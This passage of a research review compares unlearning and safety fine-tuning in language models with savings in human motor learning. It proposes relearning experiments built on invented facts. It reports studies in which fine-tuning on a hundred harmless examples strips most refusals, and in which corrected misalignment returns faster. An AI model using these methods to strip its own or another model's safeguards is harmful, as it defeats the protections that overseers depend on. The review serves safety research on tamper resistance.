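*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares data filtering with the unlearning method RMU in models of several sizes. Filtering can remove whole documents or only the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to reach normal performance, and the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. The RMU model's loss dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning began, whereas the filtered models improved gradually.

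Those figures give savings of about 33% and 92% under Ebbinghaus's formula. The estimate for the same unlearned model therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the control's training had excluded the material. Both percentages are rough, because the models didn't have matched starting points and some of the difference may be knowledge that RMU had hidden and a little training exposed again.

The gap between RMU and filtering also grew with model size. This agrees with the prediction from small simulated networks that larger models would show more savings after unlearning. It is better evidence than the simulations because it includes filtered models at each size. But it covers only one unlearning method, and the same pattern could appear if larger models had more hidden knowledge.

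Even a model that has never seen the material isn't a fixed baseline for first-time learning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering leaves no information about the excluded data in a model's weights, but doesn't determine how fast the model will learn that data later. In its experiments, a filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on its training questions after 293 updates. Rescaling some of the model's weights beforehand, without changing its outputs, raised this to 69.3%, about the same as an unfiltered model (68.9%). The two-weight network described earlier behaves the same way.

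In Deeb and Roger's terms, the rescaled model held no information about the excluded data, but it learned as fast as a model that had seen the data. This result weakens the link between fast learning and memory. An unlearned model might also relearn quickly partly because training left its weights at a scale that speeds up learning. A control model that never saw the data is therefore most useful when it has the same architecture as the unlearned model and as similar a training history as possible.

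Changes to pretraining can also slow first-time learning more than filtering alone does. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that filters out documents about a subject and also suppresses learning about it during pretraining. At every model size tested, this more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning compared with either filtering alone or RMU, with limited loss of other abilities.

In motor learning terms, this looks like anterograde interference, because earlier training slowed later learning of material the model had never mastered. Only the outcome resembles Avraham and Ivry's result, since *DETER* deliberately suppresses the subject matter, while their participants were just reaching normally.

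## Experiments on reversing and restoring safety fine-tuning

Developers use unlearning to remove facts from a model, but most safety fine-tuning only teaches it when to refuse, so the model may still know everything it declines to share. Researchers therefore test how little training it takes to remove refusals, and whether a model that has lost them relearns them faster than it first learned them. Most of the work so far is on removal.

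### How little it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested two chat models that already refused harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions and answers, then gave them 330 requests that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data raised these shares much more.

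Mixing 250 refusals into the harmless data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses to 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them, but using 1,000 did not lower it further. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes such mixing as common practice.

Newer experiments have found larger effects from less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and gave some copies extra safety training until they refused every harmful request in the test. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the Llama models gave unsafe answers to 60–86% of those requests, and the Qwen models to 64–72%.

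Guo and colleagues argue that refusals are far more fragile than knowledge, because the same training lowered a Llama model's accuracy on science questions only from 90.9% to 77.4%. But the training also lowered the score of one of the Llama models with extra safety training from 66% to 52% on a general knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, and to 31% after 5,000 harmless examples.

Refusals held up better when the researchers trained only an adapter. After training on 100 harmless examples, the adapter-trained Llama and Qwen models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% and 0.1% of the requests, respectively. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 59% and 21%. How fragile refusals look therefore depends a good deal on how much the later training changes the weights.

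### Why reversal might be so cheap

The three explanations most relevant to the comparison with motor learning make different predictions, although more than one could be partly right. The last column is an inference, because the first two explanations come from work on how models lose refusals, not how they regain them.

| Explanation | Losing refusals | Regaining refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training changes mainly the first few words of an answer | Protecting those words during later training should preserve refusals | A few examples should be enough, even for a model that never had safety training |
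| Pretraining pulls the model back | Models with more pretraining should change back faster | A second round of safety training should be about as hard as the first |
| The old behaviour was never removed and shows savings | The model should learn to comply faster than one that never complied | A model that once refused should learn to refuse faster than one that never did |

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists the first two and two others: that safety depends on a small part of the weights, and that later data that resembles the safety data can override safety training.

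*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence for the first explanation. It compares safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens and much more similar ones to the rest.

They suggest this follows from how developers train refusals. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful content and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only answers the model produces, so once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it gets almost no training on what to do later in a harmful answer.

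"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested whether the opening words of an answer matter to safety by changing the fine-tuning loss. Under the modified loss, training raised the probability of each of the first five tokens less strongly as that probability rose above the original model's. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the modified loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. After training on summarising conversations, it did so 3.2% of the time with the modified loss and 23.4% with the ordinary one, and the summaries were almost as good. This is good causal evidence that the opening words matter, but the modified loss protects a model only if the person fine-tuning it chooses to use it.

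Shallow training can't be the whole explanation, however. When Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to refusing partway through a harmful answer, its refusals survived harmless fine-tuning better, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still reverse them. The depth of safety training also varies by method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful answers more clearly as the answer gets longer, so a model that continues a harmful answer may still represent the harm internally.

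### A pull towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models have "elasticity", a tendency to go back to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data and derive an approximate rule for what happens when someone adds a little new data:

amount of old data × loss of fit to it ≈ the same for every old dataset

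If a model saw a million times as much text in pretraining as in safety training, further fine-tuning should worsen its fit to the safety data about a million times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further.

But the proof assumes a model fitted to all the data at once, including the pretraining text. Fine-tuning normally leaves that text out, so nothing in the training pulls the weights back towards fitting it unless the new examples happen to. There is therefore no particular reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to reach the balance the rule describes.

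Their experiments are more persuasive than the proof. They trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety fell faster with a small amount of unsafe data, then levelled off. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

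The models with different amounts of safety training did not start out equally safe, though, and a safer model has more safety to lose. Guo's results point the other way. Two Llama models both began with no unsafe answers. After training on the same 100 harmless examples, the one that had seen about 10,000 safety examples gave unsafe answers 59.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the one that had seen 256. The results may differ because Ji used unsafe data and Guo used harmless data.

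Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for elasticity in individual training examples. From 15,000 harmless examples, they picked the fifth with the largest gradients and the fifth with gradients closest to the median size. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 15.1% of harmful requests after training on the large-gradient examples, compared with 4.9% after training on the median ones. Its predictions were also closer to the pretrained model's after training on the large-gradient examples.

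That fits elasticity, but the large-gradient examples mostly trained the model to give short answers when it usually gave long ones. Training on them may have undone its whole style of answering, including its refusals. When Bach and colleagues checked whether the large gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights, they found only a modest relationship in the last layer (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

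*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a different account, in which training on harmless data at first avoids the weights that matter for safety and then curves towards them. It predicts that the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply the damage by 16. Safety would then fall slowly at first and rapidly later, whereas Ji and colleagues saw a rapid fall that slowed down. The theory is about harmless data, so their experiments with unsafe data don't refute it.

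### Restoring refusals with a few examples

Guo and colleagues also tried to restore safety in the models they had damaged. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones. Without further training, starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut one Llama model's rate of unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9%.

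In one study, researchers concluded that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model's internal representation of safety intact and disrupts only the last steps that turn it into a refusal. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still rose from layer to layer, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. Copying the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

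The copying result is weaker than it sounds because the last layer's activity almost completely determines the next token. Copying that activity was therefore bound to copy the refusal.

The fixed phrase also works on models that never had safety training, so its effect doesn't show that anything survived from that training either. When Qi and colleagues started a pretrained Llama-2 model's answers with refusal phrases, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Pretraining data includes plenty of text in which someone says they can't help and then doesn't, so a model can learn to continue a refusal without safety training.

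The ten-example repair has a similar gap, because Guo and colleagues don't report how many examples a model with no safety training would have needed. If ten would have been enough for that model too, there were no savings.

### Two forces in one equation

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have a theory of both losing and regaining refusals, and they tested whether earlier safety training makes later safety training faster. Their theory starts from a score, *S*, which is the probability that a model's answer counts as aligned. In the simplest case, every answer is a single token and training on one answer has no direct effect on the raw scores of the others. One training step then changes the score by approximately

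η × *S*(1 − *S*) × (driving force + rebound force)

where η is the learning rate and

- driving force = match(good) − match(bad)
- rebound force = (1 − *S*) × narrowness(bad) − *S* × narrowness(good)

Here match(good) is the probability that a random answer from the training data is identical to a random good answer from the model. Narrowness(good) is the probability that two random good answers from the model are identical. The other two terms are the same probabilities for bad answers.

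Unlike the driving force, which depends on the new training data, the rebound force depends only on how the model already behaves. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and otherwise gives one of ten bad answers, each equally often. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound force is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89. If it uses ten wordings equally often, the force is only −0.08. The theory therefore predicts that refusals learned from narrow, repetitive data are easier to reverse.

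The rebound force differs from Ji's spring because the equation has no term for the pretraining data, and both forces act only during training. The rebound force arises because probabilities add up to one, so making new answers more likely takes probability away from the model's current answers. If the new data had exactly the same mix of answers as the model, the two forces would cancel.

The full version adds up these effects over all tokens in an answer, with more weight on the early ones, which fits Qi's finding about opening words. It also allows training on one answer to affect others. Huang and colleagues assume the pattern of these effects stays roughly constant during fine-tuning, much like the fixed *K* in the linear theory.

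### Training, reversing and training again

The experiments had three stages:

| Stage | Safety | Misalignment | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe answers | Bad advice | Positive film reviews |
| 2 | Unsafe answers | Good advice | Negative film reviews |
| 3 | Safe answers | Bad advice | Positive film reviews |

Huang and colleagues also ran the sentiment experiment in reverse. The misalignment experiment used a known effect in which training on bad advice about one subject makes a model behave badly on many others.

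The researchers used the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, which they first trained briefly on ordinary instructions. They left Qwen3-8B out of the safety experiment because its developers had already given it safety training. Each stage used 8,192 examples, and the researchers varied the length of the first stage and ran everything with three random seeds.

In the second stage, the models' scores quickly returned to their starting values. This happened with bad behaviour as well as good. A few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misalignment. Ji and colleagues had reported that more safety training makes reversal faster, but in Huang's experiments reversal was fast however long the first stage lasted.

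To test the prediction about narrow data, researchers trained Llama and Gemma on four sets of refusals to the same harmful requests. One set repeated a single sentence, one used ten stock sentences, one used ordinary refusals, and one contained those ordinary refusals rewritten in ten styles, including poetic and technical. Starting from the same level of safety, models trained on narrower sets lost their refusals faster in the second stage of training, whether that stage used unsafe answers or harmless instructions.

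The rebound equation predicts this result, but Qi's account could explain it equally well, because teaching a model a single stock sentence is about the shallowest safety training possible.

The researchers started the third stage from the point in the second stage where each model's score was closest to its original value. The match had to be within 0.005 for safety and sentiment, and within 0.03 for misalignment. Models with a longer first stage improved faster in the third. Huang and colleagues call this the "rehearsal priming effect" and found it on every task and in every model they tested. They show it in learning curves but don't quantify the speed-up.

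The same thing happened with misalignment. After training on good advice had corrected a model, it became misaligned again faster if it had originally been trained on bad advice for longer. A developer who checked only the corrected model's behaviour would have no warning of this.

### Savings or a hidden head start

Faster learning from the same starting score looks like savings, and the experiment that found it was much closer in design to a motor experiment than most tests on language models are. But two models with the same score can still give different answers.

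Suppose two models each refuse half the time, and the training data contains one refusal sentence. Both models have ten possible refusals and ten equally likely bad answers. In the first model, each refusal is equally common. In the second, the sentence from the training data makes up half of all refusals. According to Huang's equation, the second model's refusal rate rises about four times as fast, even though both start at 50%. This is because the second model is already more likely to produce the training sentence, a difference that the refusal rate doesn't measure.

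Huang and colleagues found this kind of difference when they measured the probability Gemma-2-2B assigned to the original safe answers just before the third stage. Models with 128 steps of first-stage training assigned a typical token about 1.26 times the probability that the untrained model did, and models with 1,024 steps assigned it 1.40 times. Over a 20-token refusal, that gap would make the same words about eight times as likely after the longer training, although both models had the same safety score.

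The untrained model did not go through the second stage either, so part of the first increase may come from training on unsafe answers to the same kind of request. The increase from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence that a longer first stage has a larger lasting effect.

In Huang's theory, models re-align faster because of these leftover preferences. Two models that gave every possible answer the same probability would learn at the same speed, as they do in the linear theory. Under the strict definition, the result may therefore be retention that the score did not detect, like the correction still hidden in Hadjiosif's participants after 40 washout trials. Lee's experiment with Korean is stronger evidence for savings in language models, because the two models' probabilities were nearly identical before relearning began.

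The scores may also have matched less closely than the limits suggest, because the researchers estimated most of them from 1,000 answers. If the true rate were near 50%, the standard error would be about 0.016, three times the limit of 0.005. The misalignment test had only 44 prompts.

The comparison group is also a problem. Huang and colleagues say that models re-aligned much faster than they had first aligned, but they mainly compare longer and shorter first stages. A stricter control would be a model that skips the first stage, goes through the second, and then starts from the same score. Without that control, some of the speed-up could come from having seen more related text overall.

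### What carries over from motor learning

The closest motor experiment is probably Zarahn's, in which people relearned a rotation after eight trials of the opposite one. Huang's second stage also trained the opposite behaviour and stopped when the score was back at its starting point. In both cases, the original learning seems to have persisted even though behaviour looked untrained. The two-rate model explains the human result by fast forgetting, which doesn't happen in a fine-tuned model's stored weights, so the outcomes are similar but the mechanisms are different.

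The direction of the effect counts against using implicit adaptation as the guide to fine-tuning. Avraham and Ivry's participants adapted less the second time, but the models learned faster the more first-stage training they had. The two results only partly conflict, because the human effect came from ordinary reaching, whereas Huang's second stage used opposing answers. But learning an opposite rotation often eliminated people's savings as well, at least when they practised it for more than Zarahn's eight trials.

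Motor learning research also suggests that longer practice should make an adaptation harder to reverse, at least up to the few dozen trials at which the slowdown Sing and Smith measured levelled off. Huang and colleagues did not find this effect. All their first stages may have been past that point, though there is no obvious way to convert reaches into training steps.

Savings aren't needed to explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals in the first place. A model that declines to explain something still has the relevant knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. Pretraining built both over trillions of tokens, and safety training added a comparatively small change. Later training may only have to undo that change, which could be quick even if the model learns at its normal speed.

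To show savings as well, researchers would need to compare a safety-trained model with one that had never been able to comply. The models trained on filtered data come closest, but they also began without the dangerous knowledge, so that comparison cannot separate savings from retention.

### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Huang's experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Refusals trained that way can also be reversed, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023 with both models they tested. Guo and colleagues found the same fragility in models trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from people's preferences without a separate reward model, but they didn't test other forms of reinforcement learning.

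These results concern how models lose refusals, and none shows whether a model that learned to refuse through reinforcement learning, then lost that behaviour, would relearn it faster than it did the first time. Part of Huang's theory applies to any training that changes a model's raw scores, but its split into driving and rebound forces depends on the supervised loss. Huang and colleagues leave the extension to preference training for future work.

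These results also may not hold for larger models. Neither Guo nor Huang tested a model with more than about 8 billion weights, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale. If the trend Ji and colleagues found continued, larger models would lose their refusals faster at first. But that trend comes from models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, so it is a weak basis for predictions about frontier models, which are far larger and go through much more elaborate safety training.

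## Experiments that would test the comparison

Most relearning experiments on language models lack at least one of the groups needed to test an idea from motor learning. Six experiments could include those groups, using only invented facts and harmless habits of style. A model with one or two billion weights would be large enough, and the experiments would need little computing time. Zhou ran the whole savings study on one graphics processor in about 300 hours. The designs and predictions are inferences from the motor results, though other researchers have already run parts of several of the designs.

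### Savings for facts from a matched start

The first experiment would take the output matching that Lee and colleagues used for whole capabilities and apply it to single facts like those in Zhou's study. Zhou's facts still had a head start when relearning began.

Suppose researchers invent 200 facts, such as "The lighthouse at Corvane is green", each with eight possible answers. They then train three groups of models from the same pretrained weights:

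| Group | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | Learns the 200 facts | Copies a reference model |
| Familiar control | Sees the same questions with answers that change at random | Copies the same reference model |
| Fresh control | Trains on unrelated text for as many steps | Copies the same reference model |

The reference model was never trained on the facts, so training the taught group to copy its probabilities removes the facts from that group. The familiar control is trained on the questions without learning any particular answer, unlike Zhou's wrong-answer group.

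The researchers then reteach each fact in a separate run, each starting from the saved weights with a fresh optimiser. They test the model after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, as Zhou did. This spacing puts most of the tests early, when the model is learning fastest. They measure how many steps it takes for the average probability of the right answer to reach 50%.

In one run, the familiar control might average 0.42 at step 8 and 0.66 at step 16, so it reaches 0.50 a third of the way between them. The taught model might average 0.38 at step 4 and 0.62 at step 8, and so reach 0.50 halfway. Zhou's method of filling in the gaps works on the logarithm of the step number plus one, which gives

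- control: 9 × (17/9)^(1/3) − 1 = 10.1 steps
- taught: 5 × (9/5)^(1/2) − 1 = 5.7 steps
- savings index: 1 − 5.7/10.1 = 44%

The experiment must be repeated because results vary with the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the order of its examples. Eight seeds require 24 models and 4,800 short relearning runs. For each seed, the researchers take the natural logarithm of the ratio of taught to control steps, then average the eight values. If the average is −0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.20, the savings are 43%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 52%. Three seeds with the same average and standard deviation would give an interval from 7% to 66%.

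The interval has to be computed across seeds rather than facts. All 200 facts in a model share one training history, so even very consistent results across them are weak evidence of what another training run would produce. Zhou computed intervals across facts within each trained model and acknowledges that three seeds are too few to estimate the variation between runs. *Lost but not erased* computed its relearning intervals across seeds.

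If fine-tuned models resemble Hadjiosif's participants, the taught group should relearn faster than both controls. If it relearns faster than only the fresh control, that would suggest that the model had become better at this kind of question without keeping anything about the individual facts. A negative index would resemble the attenuation that Avraham and Ivry found.

An index close to zero would refute the prediction, but showing this takes more runs than showing a large effect. If the true savings were zero, eight seeds with the same spread would give an interval from about −18% to 15%. About 20 seeds would narrow it to within 10% of zero.

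### How closely the models have to match

Zhou originally planned to treat two training histories as equivalent once the Jensen–Shannon distance between their answer probabilities fell below 0.03. The lowest distance in a working model was about 0.042. Even models with the same history that differed only in their seed were 0.040 apart on average at their closest. Further training would not have made the 0.03 margin reasonable, because two runs of the same experiment would have failed it.

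Researchers should therefore measure this floor before they choose a margin. Eight control models give 28 pairs, and the distances within those pairs show how much variation to expect from the seed alone. The figure of 0.040 applies only to Zhou's models and questions. Copying the same reference would probably bring all the models closer together, so in the experiment above, researchers would have to measure the floor after the copying stage.

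The floor is the smallest sensible margin, but a difference of that size may still matter. Zhou's 0.042 was almost at the floor, yet the odds of the right answer were about 1.5 times as high for taught facts. Differences between seeds should make the right answer more likely for some facts and less likely for others, whereas a leftover memory should make it more likely for most facts. A second check should therefore average the signed difference in log odds.

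The researchers can set the tolerance for this second check in relearning steps. If a first-time learner gains 0.5 nats per step, a leftover gap of 0.05 nats corresponds to a tenth of a step. That would hardly change the 4.4 steps the taught model saved in the example.

The compared models may also need to match on more than the removed facts. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and use those lists to score facts. They compared unlearned models with models retrained without the removed facts, and gave both the same further training on other true facts. They needed the retrained models for comparison because facts in a graph help to predict one another, so even these models partly predicted the missing facts.

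One unlearned model initially ranked the removed facts nearly as low as the retrained model did. With further training, its ranking of those facts improved more than the retrained model's did, by about as much as unlearning had lowered it. To remove a fact, the unlearning method had changed the numbers representing the things the fact was about, which also made the model worse at ranking other true facts about them. Further training repaired this damage, which the retrained model didn't have, and the repair also restored the removed fact.

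In the lighthouse experiment, the models should therefore also match on other facts about Corvane and on the exact sentences the researchers will use for relearning.

### Collapse, ceilings and unequal training

A match is useful only if the models still work. Zhou tried to force a match by overwriting the facts. This reduced the gap to about 0.09 nats, but only because both models were guessing. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to about 1,900.

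Measuring perplexity only on general text can miss localized damage. Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU left a Llama model's perplexity on general text unchanged but raised it about a hundredfold on closely related text that the model was supposed to retain after unlearning. A relearning test should therefore measure perplexity on both kinds of text. It should also include training each model on new facts, because a damaged model may learn everything slowly.

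Ceiling effects can reverse the sign of the result. Zhou measured how much the log odds rose during relearning. Before training on other material had caused any forgetting, savings by this measure were −4.89 nats, because the taught facts had hardly any room to improve and the control facts had plenty. After 25 steps of other material, savings were still −2.72 nats.

Counting steps to a fixed criterion avoids this problem, but a fact already past the criterion takes zero steps, so retention looks like perfect savings. Other facts may not reach the criterion within 64 steps. Dropping them would favour the group with more failures, so the analysis should record them as taking more than 64 steps, as Zhou did.

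Unequal training is harder to spot because two models can train for the same number of steps and still be treated differently. Zhou saved the models only when all the histories had passed their learning checks at the same step. Each relearning step then used every relearning sentence for the fact at once, so sentence order couldn't differ between groups.

A low learning rate can also preserve old material artificially. Developers often reduce the rate late in training, so the weights change less. Plantinga and colleagues removed this reduction from their speech experiment so that it couldn't explain the traces of the first language. Relearning tests should also try several learning rates, as Lee's did, since one rate may suit one group better than another.

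### Four ways to remove a fact

The second experiment would test whether the method of removal affects savings. Researchers would make four copies of each taught model and remove the facts in a different way from each:

- teach one fixed wrong answer to each question
- train the model to say it doesn't know
- use gradient ascent on the right answers
- train on unrelated text until the facts fade

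Each method needs its own familiar-control model that goes through the same removal. Otherwise, a method that slows all learning would seem to have erased the facts.

Training on unrelated text may not lower the right answer's average probability to chance, which is 12.5% with eight possible answers. The researchers could instead stop every method when that average reaches 25%, and start counting each control's steps when its average rises past 25%.

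If the comparison with implicit adaptation holds, savings should be largest after unrelated text, the nearest equivalent of washout without feedback, and smallest after a fixed wrong answer. Equal savings after all four methods, or the opposite order, would refute this prediction.

Song and colleagues have run part of this comparison on a much larger scale, but their models started relearning from different levels, and the methods didn't have separate controls. The depth of removal depended on each method's settings, so a fair test would need to run each method at several strengths.

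Gradient ascent would probably need more seeds than the other methods. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that in linear regression, gradient ascent magnifies differences between models that learned the same data in a different order. In the linear theory's notation, each step of ordinary training on a single item multiplies a difference in the models' outputs by 1 − η*K*, while each step of gradient ascent multiplies it by 1 + η*K*. If η*K* is 0.1, 50 steps of ordinary training shrink the difference to about 0.5% of its original size, and 50 steps of gradient ascent make it 117 times as large. The paper also reports that language models with different training orders diverged within a few steps of unlearning.

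### One habit after its opposite

Researchers could test anterograde interference by teaching models to end their answers with an invented word, "Tovel", and then with "Marrin" instead. Different groups of models would train on "Tovel" for 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 steps before switching.

Learning "Tovel" also teaches a model to end its answers with a sign-off, which should make "Marrin" easier to learn. The control model for each length of training would therefore train on both words equally often, so that it learns to sign off without favoring either word.

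The measure is the log odds of "Marrin" against "Tovel" whenever the model adds a sign-off. Following Sing and Smith, the researchers would wait until the two words were equally likely, then measure progress over the next 25 steps. They should also restart the optimiser at that point.

Sing and Smith's results predict that learning will be slower than in the controls, and that the slowdown will grow with the amount of "Tovel" training and then level off. If every group learned at the same speed from the matched point, the earlier training would only have made the model start further behind. Faster learning after more "Tovel" training would contradict the prediction.

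There is some reason to expect that last result. In some experiments, animals that kept practising a task after mastering it adapted faster when the experimenter swapped the right and wrong choices, although psychologists have disputed how general this is. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) proposes that extra practice improves features useful for both versions of the task. In the paper's simulation, a small network first learned to classify smells. When the researchers then swapped the labels and retrained only the network's last layer, it learned the swapped task faster than a network with random features.

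However, that comparison leaves out most of the conflict, because the paper's equations start both networks with an output of zero and neither has an old answer to unlearn. A comparison with random features also can't show what happens when training on the first task increases from 100 steps to 1,000. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) finds that reversal behaviour in simple networks varies with the relative scale of their initial weights, so the result for a language model may depend on how the researchers train it.

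*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) comes closer to a direct test. It reports that image-recognition networks learned a second task more slowly than the first, but learned the third to tenth tasks increasingly quickly. Old tasks also took less retraining each time they came back. A study with only two sign-offs might therefore capture an unusual early stage. Adding several more sign-offs would show whether the slowdown lasts.

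*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that, within a prompt, earlier information interfered with later information more than the reverse in all 39 models it tested. But the models' weights didn't change, so the result can't show how one round of training affects the next.

The same experiment could separate the effect of time from that of further training. Between learning "Tovel" and "Marrin", some copies would sit idle for a month, while others would be trained for 100 or 1,000 steps on text without sign-offs. The idle month should have no effect. If it does have one, the software or procedure must have changed.

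Lerner's participants recovered their learning speed within about six hours. If everyday movement caused that recovery, intervening training might restore a model's learning speed too. If the participants needed only time, a model's learning could stay slow through training that doesn't change the relevant weights.

### Going back to the original wording

Heald's theory predicts that people relearn faster when they get a cue that they are back in the original situation. For a language model, the prompt's format could serve as that cue.

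Researchers could teach a model the invented facts as numbered quiz entries, train it to unlearn them in ordinary conversation, and then reteach them either as quiz entries or in letters between friends. They would train control models on other facts in all three formats. The theory predicts more savings with the quiz entries than with the letters, so equal savings in both would count against it.

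The models must also match their controls in every format before relearning starts. If the answers come back as soon as the quiz heading appears, the model had retained them despite the removal. Zhou found an average distance of 0.191 between one model's answer probabilities for differently worded versions of a question. Researchers who claim that two models match therefore have to specify which wordings the claim covers.

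To help explain any difference between the two formats, the researchers could reteach 40 of the 200 facts and test the model on the other 160. If the quiz format makes the model use its old memories again, many of those 160 should return together in that format, and fewer in the letters. If relearning only rebuilds facts one at a time, accuracy on the 160 should improve little in either format.

Zhou found savings even though the relearning sentences were always worded differently from the original ones, so savings don't require the original wording. But the study can't show whether reusing that wording would have increased the savings.

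### Rehearsing just before removal

The fifth experiment would test the reconsolidation prediction. A stored model doesn't change with time, so rehearsal "long before" removal has to mean that the model trains on something else between rehearsal and removal.

| Group | First | Then | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rehearsal | 1,000 steps of unrelated text | 20 steps on the target facts | Removal |
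| Early rehearsal | 20 steps on the target facts | 1,000 steps of unrelated text | Removal |
| Other rehearsal | 1,000 steps of unrelated text | 20 steps on different facts | Removal |

All the models would have learned the target facts beforehand. Removal would begin with a fresh optimiser and continue until recall of the target facts had fallen to the same level in every group. The researchers would record how many steps this took and then measure savings. Reconsolidation predicts that the models with recent rehearsal will relearn more slowly than those with early rehearsal. Equal or faster relearning would refute it, and is more likely given the human results.

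In a related experiment, Yu and colleagues trained five language models on the same four datasets, varying where one dataset came in the training order, and then tried to unlearn that dataset with three methods. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning had the least effect when the model had learned the dataset last. In one small Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the answers it targeted by 0.18 when the dataset came last, and by 5.3 to 7.9 when it came earlier.

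This makes it doubtful that a recently used memory is easier to remove. But Yu and colleagues varied when the models first learned the material, not when they rehearsed it, and didn't test relearning.

Gradient ascent starts slowly on confident answers, which may explain part of their result, so the experiment should also include replacement training. But confidence can't explain the whole result, because some of their models had nearly identical probabilities before unlearning and still diverged.

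### A network that can't change its features

The last experiment would repeat the first one in a linearised copy of the same network. For each possible next word, the linearised network replaces the usual raw score with

linearised score = original score + gradient × (current weights − original weights)

The researchers calculate the gradient at the pretrained weights and never update it, so the network can still learn but its features stay fixed. This fixed-feature network and the ordinary network would both go through teaching, removal and relearning.

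Matching the groups in two ways, once on accuracy and once on the probability of every possible answer, would help to identify the source of any savings:

| Network | Savings after matching on accuracy | Savings after matching on all probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Could come from changed features, hidden differences in probability, or both | Point to changed features |
| Linearised | Point to hidden differences in probability | Shouldn't occur |

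The lower right-hand cell is a check on the experiment. Savings there would mean that the models didn't really match or that the training differed between groups.

This resembles Zarahn's comparison of models with fixed and changing learning rates. If savings in networks also depend on a change in how the networks learn, the ordinary network should show savings and the linearised one should not, even with all probabilities matched. If neither network shows savings, there is no effect for changed features to explain.

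None of the work covered here has used linearisation to test savings, but the technique exists. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) fine-tuned models directly in linearised form. A cheaper approach is to train the ordinary network while pulling its weights back towards their starting values. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried this on a language model with 125 million weights. On a film-review task, they measured the gap between its predictions and those of a linearised version:

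| Strength of the pull | Gap in predictions (Kullback–Leibler divergence) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 10 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.320 | 89.3% |

Even the strongest pull closed less than half of the gap, and it reduced accuracy. Savings in such a network could still come from features that changed slightly, so the experiment needs exact linearisation.

A linear approximation can still be useful for studying relearning. Fazel and colleagues used one to predict how further training would bring removed facts back, and used those predictions to choose their changes to the model. This reduced the extra recovery by 46% to 82% compared with the strongest earlier method for knowledge graphs, depending on the dataset and type of embedding. Some recovery therefore seems to result from how facts share weights, and it could also appear in a linearised network if the experimenter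 hadn't matched the models on neighbouring facts.

The two networks may also forget at different rates. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that image classifiers whose features changed more also forgot more. The same number of removal steps might therefore leave more of the facts in the linearised network, so the researchers should stop removal in each network at the same level of performance.

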